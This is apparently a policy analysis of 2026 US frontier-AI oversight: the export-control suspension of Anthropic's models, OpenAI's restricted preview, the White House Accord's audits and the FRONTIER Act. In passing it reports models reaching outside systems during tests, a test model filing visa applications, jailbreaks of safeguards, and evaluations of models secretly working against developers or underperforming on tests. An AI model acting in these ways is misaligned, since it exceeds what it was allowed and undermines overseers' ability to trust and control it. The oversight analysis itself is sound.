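The administration had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day in office and resisted most regulation after that. A law firm's summary on Mondaq attributes the change in policy to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days to examine such models before release, but the final version reduced this to 30 days.

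Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models".

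The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. It lets a company ask whether a model it is still developing is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer.

One section of the order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) accordingly described the arrangement as an "early look" at powerful models. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore turn to export law ten days later without contradicting the order's wording, even if companies had read the disclaimer more broadly.

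Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that a company can't decline the designation, even though it can decline to hand over a model, and that the designation rests on a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The designation imposes no duty by itself, so his objection matters mainly if another agency acts on the designation. A more serious limitation is that the benchmark measures only hacking, so a model could be very good at helping someone make a pathogen and still fall outside the order, much as it could pass China's content test.

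### The export-control letter of 12 June

Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter restricting access to both models. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic could not separate them from other users at short notice, so it switched the models off for all its customers.

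The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the decision and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences.

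Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using that regulation against all foreigners.

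It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. Someone in Canada who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which implies that it lacks that power now.

The government's best reply is that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by training their own model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.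 The legal objections seem strong, but they concern Commerce's authority, not how dangerous the models were.

Anthropic and the government disagree about the danger. Officials had heard from an American company that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the warning came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the committee. He said the government had made its own assessment and pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

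Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic added that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Public reports summarised by Mayer Brown describe a much more serious technique that gave access to the model's full ability to discover unknown flaws and write code to exploit them. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the government's assessment.

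On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, but left Fable offline. Commerce ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. By then Anthropic had added further safeguards against hacking. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, puts the length of the shutdown at 19 days.

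### OpenAI's limited preview

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch. The officials cited security concerns but no law that required OpenAI to agree.

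OpenAI agreed anyway, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations, whose names it did not publish, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had accepted the limits as the quickest way to a general release, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

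CAISI then tested the model further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the public got access the next day. A White House official rejected the description: "No such permission is required or granted."

Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He didn't describe them, so people outside the talks can't judge whether they made the model safer. He thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

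### The unpublished framework

The executive order's deadline for the model evaluation framework was 1 August. Three days later, officials went through a draft in Washington with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

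It was unclear that day whether the text was final. The Center for American Progress later wrote in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration had reportedly completed it in early August. A company has to take part to learn the terms. Reddy makes a similar point about the benchmark in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, since a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered.

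The public has also lost its main source of information about government testing. CAISI, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Closer ties to the White House might bring it more money, which it needs, but they also make it harder for staff to deliver a finding that the White House doesn't want.

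### The task force since October

On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), the task force is to recommend how the government can respond better to AI incidents "under existing authorities". Its creation therefore gave the government no new power to stop a release.

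Under the charter it adopted on 15 October, the task force has until about 12 February 2027 to decide what role the government should play. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about hacks, breaches and jailbreaks. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and the task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

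On 3 December the task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September, and agreed on dates for some of their promises, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The task force has not published the framework for reviewing models or any criteria for restricting them.

### Whether the government was licensing models

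Only one of the two cases involved a licence in the strict sense, a permission without which an activity is unlawful.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The commerce secretary | OpenAI, at the request of White House officials |
| Criterion | None published | None published |
| Notice | None; the letter took effect after launch | A request before launch |
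| Way to challenge it | Talks with Commerce, or a lawsuit | OpenAI could lawfully refuse |
| Sanction for going ahead | Penalties under export law | None in law, but Commerce could send a letter |
| How it ended | Commerce withdrew the requirement | OpenAI launched after further tests and talks |

The Anthropic letter meets the definition because it explicitly required a licence. Although the requirement covered only foreigners, the company had no practical way to keep serving Americans. The White House correctly said that OpenAI needed no licence, but OpenAI had just seen the government take its closest rival's models off the market. Kessler removed any doubt in July when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

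The Center for American Progress concludes that these steps together amount to a licensing system. That fairly describes how the companies behaved in June and July, but the system has a weak foundation. As Reddy points out, a developer could refuse a request and bet that the government wouldn't escalate. It could also bet that a court would reject the theory that answering a foreigner's question is an export. No developer is known to have tried. The threat of export controls would also be weaker against a company that publishes its weights, since export rules exempt software that is already widely available and nobody can recall the copies.

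China's system is more restrictive than the American one, but its rules are easier to find. Chinese developers can look up the number of test questions and the pass mark before they apply, whereas American developers have no public document showing which result would keep a model off the market.

### The precedent of encryption

The government has reviewed sensitive technology before without keeping the threshold secret. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, compares the framework with export controls on encryption. For decades, the government has published the key length, in bits, at which those controls begin, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A software company could check its product against that number to see whether it needed to apply. Controls on computing hardware also use published performance figures.

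The comparison with encryption is inexact because an engineer chooses the length of a key and can state it before writing any code, whereas a model's hacking ability becomes clear only in testing, sometimes months after release. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could also train models to do badly on them. These are good reasons to keep the questions secret, but not to hide the kinds of ability that trigger a review, such as breaking into a defended network without human help.

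De Mooy suggests a public screen, based on computing power or capability, that would tell companies when to expect a review. Computing power alone would miss some dangerous models, as it does in the state laws, so she would combine it with capability tests and checks on later changes to a model. Mayer Brown says Commerce could use existing export law. Once the department has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish a control in a category reserved for newly controlled items. Unlike the June letter, this would apply the same rule to every developer.

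She also wants a time limit on each review, after which the company could release its model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. Companies could appeal to another authority. The public would receive yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, none of which would reveal how to carry out an attack.

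### The case for acting quickly

The administration's critics concede much of its case. De Mooy accepts that it is reasonable to review models with advanced hacking ability before release. The Center for American Progress writes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic disputed the letter but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

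Speed was the letter's main advantage. If someone had found a reliable way past Fable's safeguards, attackers could have used it against hospitals or banks within hours, whereas a public rule would have taken months to write. A mistaken restriction can be lifted, as this one was, more easily than stolen data can be recovered or damaged systems repaired. Anthropic added safeguards before its models came back, and OpenAI made changes before GPT-5.6's general release. This suggests the government had some influence on safety, although the changes remain mostly secret.

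This argument justifies the first few days much better than the weeks that followed. Once the models were offline, the emergency was over, and Commerce had time to consult other departments and tell Anthropic in writing what was wrong and what would fix it. Urgency does not explain keeping the August framework secret.

### Favouritism and retaliation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic raised concerns about the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The NSA, whose director decides which models the executive order covers, is part of the same department. Michael, who is building the incident reporting system, also works there.

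There is no direct evidence that the June letter was retaliation. The administration restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later and lifted Anthropic's controls within the month. Neither action fits a simple plan to punish one company. Still, Anthropic received a binding order without warning, although it had worked with the government on testing, while OpenAI received a request. The difference could reflect the dispute, or just that Fable was already on sale. Published criteria would let outsiders check why the companies were treated differently and protect honest officials from suspicion of retaliation.

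Small differences in how officials treat developers could have large competitive effects, and could change which company is ahead without any ban. Suppose two developers are three months apart and the government reviews each new model for 30 days. Equal waits would leave the gap unchanged, but if officials held the leader's model for the full period and cleared the follower's at once, the leader would lose a third of its lead.

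The choice of trusted partners carries a similar risk. About 100 companies and agencies got access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and nobody published the criteria for joining them. No published rule would prevent an administration from giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the other, a hypothetical raised by the Center for American Progress.

Members of both parties have criticised this way of governing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation did not mean more national security.

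### From a few executives to a few officials

In April, Anthropic's leaders decided on their own to withhold Mythos Preview and chose which organisations could use it. By the end of June, officials were making or approving both kinds of decision for later models. This was an improvement in one respect, because the company could still hold back a model and the government could now stop one too, so an optimistic chief executive could no longer decide alone to release it. The government also heard a warning from outside Anthropic, the kind of independent evidence a second reviewer should bring.

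However, the number of people with the final say hardly grew. One cabinet secretary signed the June letter without a review by other departments. A bank or hospital left off the list of partners had no more right to appeal to Commerce than it had previously had to appeal to Anthropic. The public learned less than before. Anthropic had explained in April why it was holding back its model, but the Commerce letter contained no details of the danger, and Anthropic at first received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

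The government faces checks that a private company does not. Congress questioned Kessler in public, a customer could sue, and voters can remove a president. These checks are slow compared with a 19-day shutdown, and they work badly when the evidence is secret. A court can't easily decide whether officials acted reasonably if it doesn't know what test they applied.

Several bills in Congress would write model approval into law. A law could preserve the speed of the June letter by letting officials stop a release immediately, while requiring them to give the company written reasons within days. The restriction would expire unless a court or a separate agency renewed it. Anthropic has asked for a statutory process, and the Center for American Progress wants judicial review and mandatory disclosure of any restriction. The administration has so far preferred to keep its discretion.

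## The White House Accord and outside auditors

The administration kept its own framework for reviewing models unpublished but encouraged the companies to check themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six companies promised four layers of control over frontier models, including an assessment by outsiders. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

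### Four layers and their deadlines

On 3 December the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on dates for these promises. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, citing a White House statement.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
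| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the wording about hacking to incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems during tests.

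The Accord omits most of the rules that would make the outside assessment demanding. It doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Nobody has to publish the results, and a company that hires no auditor, or ignores what the auditor finds, faces no penalty. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this "self-policing" with the government reviews the president had ordered in June. A company that lied about an audit could still get into legal trouble, for example under California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

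The accord also defines the auditor's task loosely. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outsider assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass, as it can with ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The accord also allows an "auditor or evaluator", so a company can hire someone who tests its models but never examines how the company makes decisions.

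Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum internal standards are due, so some auditors will start with little to check against. The board committees may also hold their first meetings before any outside auditor has reported. This order is forgivable in the first round, but a deadline for the first audit report would have been more useful than one for signing the contract.

### Internal and external audit

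The Accord's internal team resembles internal audit at a large company. Internal auditors are employees who check other employees' work, preferably reporting to the board instead of the managers they examine. They work there all year, know which systems matter and can follow up a problem on the day they find it. An external auditor knows the company less well but doesn't depend on it for a career, so customers, investors and officials have more reason to trust the findings.

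If an internal auditor discovers that staff skipped a test before using a new model, the company may run the test that same week. An outside auditor who visits twice a year could not have gotten it done so quickly. But if managers decide the test doesn't matter, the public will probably never hear that it was skipped.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that internal audit depends too much on the company to give outsiders credible assurance by itself. The proposal cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting manufacturers certify too much of their own work. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that would carry out external audits, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the Boeing example supports it.

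The Accord gives internal auditors some protection by having them report to an independent board committee. This protection is weaker at Meta and SpaceX, where one shareholder controls the votes that elect the board. The Accord also leaves open whether internal auditors must be separate from the people who run the controls, so they could end up checking their own work.

### Auditing the whole company

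Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. These audits would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The Accord's wording clearly covers misuse and unintended behaviour, but does not mention stolen models or emotional dependence.

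Outsiders who only use the public product can't tell whether a company tested a different version or left out a bad result. A serious auditor would need to test versions with safeguards removed, read training logs and records of release decisions, and interview staff. To protect trade secrets, the auditor could work on the company's premises or in an isolated computing environment. Companies already use similar arrangements when they show confidential files to potential buyers. The company should not see the auditor's test questions, because it could train its models to pass them.

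An accurate audit of one model can still give a false picture of the company. The public chatbot may have good safeguards while staff use a more capable model with few restrictions. Engineers may connect the audited model to new tools the week after the audit. A model that behaves well in conversation may cause harm as part of an agent that carries out hundreds of steps. Safeguards on a product offer little protection if a thief can copy the model's weights from a poorly defended server and run the model without them.

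Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together. Hardware matters because if a company's chips have done much more computation than its declared projects explain, it may have trained a model that it hasn't told the auditors about.

### Four levels of assurance

No audit can establish everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

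| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Standard tests revealed no obvious danger, and the documents match the stated policy | Abilities that need skilled testing to bring out, practice that differs from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
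| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; training logs, decision records, models without safeguards, interviews across the company | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure in the cases examined | Problems in systems outside the sample, secret training runs, skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and decisions, with constant monitoring | The company has carried out no major undisclosed training run, and has not hidden most kinds of corner-cutting | Deception that disables the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
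| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the chips | The company is keeping to its commitments even if it has tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in cryptography |

The levels measure the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. At AAL-1, a typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A press office could easily turn this into a claim that the model is safe. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem, because the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud.

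Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and recommend that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 impossible with existing technology, but thought both might become feasible during 2027 with enough investment. They suggest that a safety agreement between the United States and China might need AAL-4, which borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties. Amodei's proposal for an understanding with authoritarian states may therefore depend on a kind of audit that is not yet possible.

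By their rough estimates, an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels cost several million dollars a year. These sums are tiny compared with what the leading companies spend on computing, so price isn't a plausible reason for them to stop at AAL-1. The shortage of qualified auditors and companies' reluctance to open their records are much bigger constraints.

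Audit findings also go out of date quickly. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, observes that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters, such as a company's management, once or twice a year, and using software to continuously monitor its products for changes. An audit's conclusion would lapse automatically after a significant change to the model or its safeguards. That is better than the three-year life of an ISO certificate, but experts haven't agreed on how large a change must be to count as significant.

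### Who could do the work

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Most were at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff. In December 2025 eight organisations, all American or British, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. The founders included METR, the research institute RAND and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks.

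Accounting firms, law firms and security testers could supply more auditors. They know how to examine confidential records or break into a network, but few can tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists for such questions while remaining responsible for the whole audit.

Nobody needs a licence to work as an AI auditor, although the FRONTIER Act would create licensed assessors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise in testing frontier models and be independent of the company, which includes owning no shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would also restrict consulting for audit clients and impose a waiting period on people who move between a developer and its auditor. They allow some exceptions for specialists, since many of the best-qualified people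 own shares in AI companies.

Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's income. A firm whose only clients were the Accord's six signatories would get about 17 percent of its income from each if they all paid the same amount. Brundage and colleagues recognise that frontier AI may need a higher limit for this reason. Auditors could also take on other kinds of clients.

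Anthropic and OpenAI had brought in outsiders before the December meeting. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The announcement came soon after California's attorney general sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control".

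OpenAI's evaluators can see unfinished models, source code and training data, much more than most outsiders have had access to. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. These evaluators have some of the access needed for AAL-2, but none of the tasks described covers the company's overall security or how its leaders approve a release.

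Goodfire will help OpenAI analyse and debug models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, so its role differs from an auditor's. This may improve safety more than another outside report would, but Goodfire would be badly placed to judge the finished model impartially.

METR now works with both leading companies, so it can compare their practices, but any blind spot in its methods would affect both.

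The December deadline matters more for the other signatories. In January, Brundage and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind often used outside assessors without naming them, and that Meta and xAI used them less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture is so large that it wouldn't depend on the audit fee, but it has other reasons to keep Anthropic happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other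 business with a developer should do this work.

Their concern has a precedent. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting work there, before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Andersen was auditing some arrangements it had helped design, and it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client.

Nonprofits don't have a consulting business to protect, but they need the companies' permission to see anything important. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get access to the next model. Anthropic is discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money, so they wouldn't depend on company fees, though they would still need the companies to grant access.

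Auditors also rely on employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would leave auditors able to learn little from interviewing them.

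### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a new way of hiring and paying the auditors.

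Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit often cost less than taking and analysing the required samples would have, which suggests that some auditors skipped samples. The written rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm for inaccurate reports.

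The experiment included all 473 plants that had to hire a private auditor in two industrial regions. In each region, the researchers randomly assigned half the plants to a new system for two years. These plants had to use an auditor chosen at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Engineers from an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

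Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a violation or a suspiciously clean result. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors.

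The plants also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that emissions fell by 28 percent. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited whom.

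Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. A separate comparison by Duflo and colleagues suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but this evidence is weaker because the comparison was not randomized.

### From factories to AI developers

AI evaluators face the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, since the company they examine decides whether to hire them again. Gujarat's certification and rotation rules resemble many safeguards now proposed for AI audits. Those rules failed while plants chose and paid their auditors, so similar rules for AI auditors may fail if developers keep that power.

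Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI audits are harder to check than pollution audits. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again, but no instrument measures the risk that a model will escape control. Having a second team repeat an AI auditor's tests with the same access would expose invented or careless results, but it couldn't settle an honest disagreement about whether the safeguards were good enough.

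Random checks also deter cheating less when there are few audits. If each reading has a 20 percent chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who fakes ten readings has an 89 percent chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an AI auditor who writes two dishonest reports a year would have only a 36 percent chance. A supervisor of AI auditors would therefore need to repeat a much larger share of the work, perhaps the main tests in every audit.

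Random assignment would also be difficult. Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants, but there are only a few frontier developers, and many evaluators specialise in one kind of risk. Drawing from all evaluators might send biologists to examine a company's defences against hackers. A separate draw for each speciality would avoid this but might have only two or three entrants.

Central payment is easier to copy. If a thorough audit cost $5 million a year, the six signatories could cover their audits by putting $30 million a year into a common fund. The fund's managers would choose the auditors and decide whether to renew their contracts, so a company could not drop an auditor over a critical report. Companies would also have to give up the right to refuse an auditor, or they could still punish one by withholding access.

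The evidence from Gujarat gives good grounds to expect that paying auditors independently would make audits more honest, but much weaker grounds to expect safer models unless the results also reach someone who can act on them. Gujarat's plants sent their audits to a regulator that could fine them or cut off their water and electricity. Under the Accord, the reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

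### An oversight board for auditors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would probably benefit from stricter entry requirements for auditors. Even so, the Accord does not answer her question.

After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation, to supervise the auditors of companies that sell shares to the public. The law let the board inspect auditors' work, investigate failures, impose fines and decide who could perform these audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, had to approve the board's rules.

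Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than the civil service and revise its standards faster than a legislature, while government approval would give those standards authority. It would accredit auditors, sometimes have a second team repeat an audit, and withdraw accreditation from auditors whose work was bad. Many board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to prevent the industry from capturing the body. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members. That might make the body's standards more acceptable abroad, but Congress would be unlikely to give other countries such power over American companies.

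Financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign the findings personally. The same requirement would suit AI audits, where the signature would work much like an engineer's seal.

The PCAOB is an imperfect model, however. Its inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for neglecting details and following procedures mechanically. Companies also continued to choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change auditors periodically, but Congress left this out of the law. The board's inspections resemble the repeat visits in Gujarat, but the auditors are not assigned at random or paid from a central fund.

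Financial auditors also had the advantage of long-established accounting rules. AI auditors have no agreed equivalent, and INCITS's frontier standard is still in development. Until a standard exists, a supervisor could check whether an auditor had been thorough and honest, but would struggle to judge whether the auditor was right to pass the company.

A central fund to pay AI auditors would be easier to introduce before they build businesses that depend on their clients' goodwill. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. The Accord's signatories have to hire auditors by the same date, and no such fund exists.

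## The FRONTIER Act and licensed private assessors

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require the largest developers to hire an assessor licensed by the government. It would not license the developers or their models. Under the White House Accord, each company picks its own auditor, and the auditor does not need a licence.

### Where the idea comes from

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They thought governments lacked the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and they didn't trust companies to regulate themselves. In their scheme, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company must hire one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence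 of any that fails to deliver the outcome.

This works best when officials can measure the outcome, for example by counting crashes of self-driving cars. For frontier models, which have no comparable accident record, the government would mostly have to judge a private regulator by its methods.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that developers could opt in to oversight by a private body, which would check that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for licensed assessors, wanted several such bodies to try different approaches. He also hoped that an intermediary could help rivals share safety findings, since competition law makes it risky for them to do so directly.

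This bargain would limit victims' ability to sue. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could no longer sue the developer, however lax the certification had been. A developer that preferred to risk lawsuits could stay out of the scheme.

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a similar exchange. Developers certified by state-designated private bodies would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year and instead enacted SB 53, which imposed disclosure duties.

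### Three tiers of developer

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill keeps Ball's private assessors, but it makes hiring one mandatory for the largest developers instead of voluntary, and it omits the protection from lawsuits that Ball proposed in return.

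| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | One with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; have a yearly compliance audit; report on risks from internal use |
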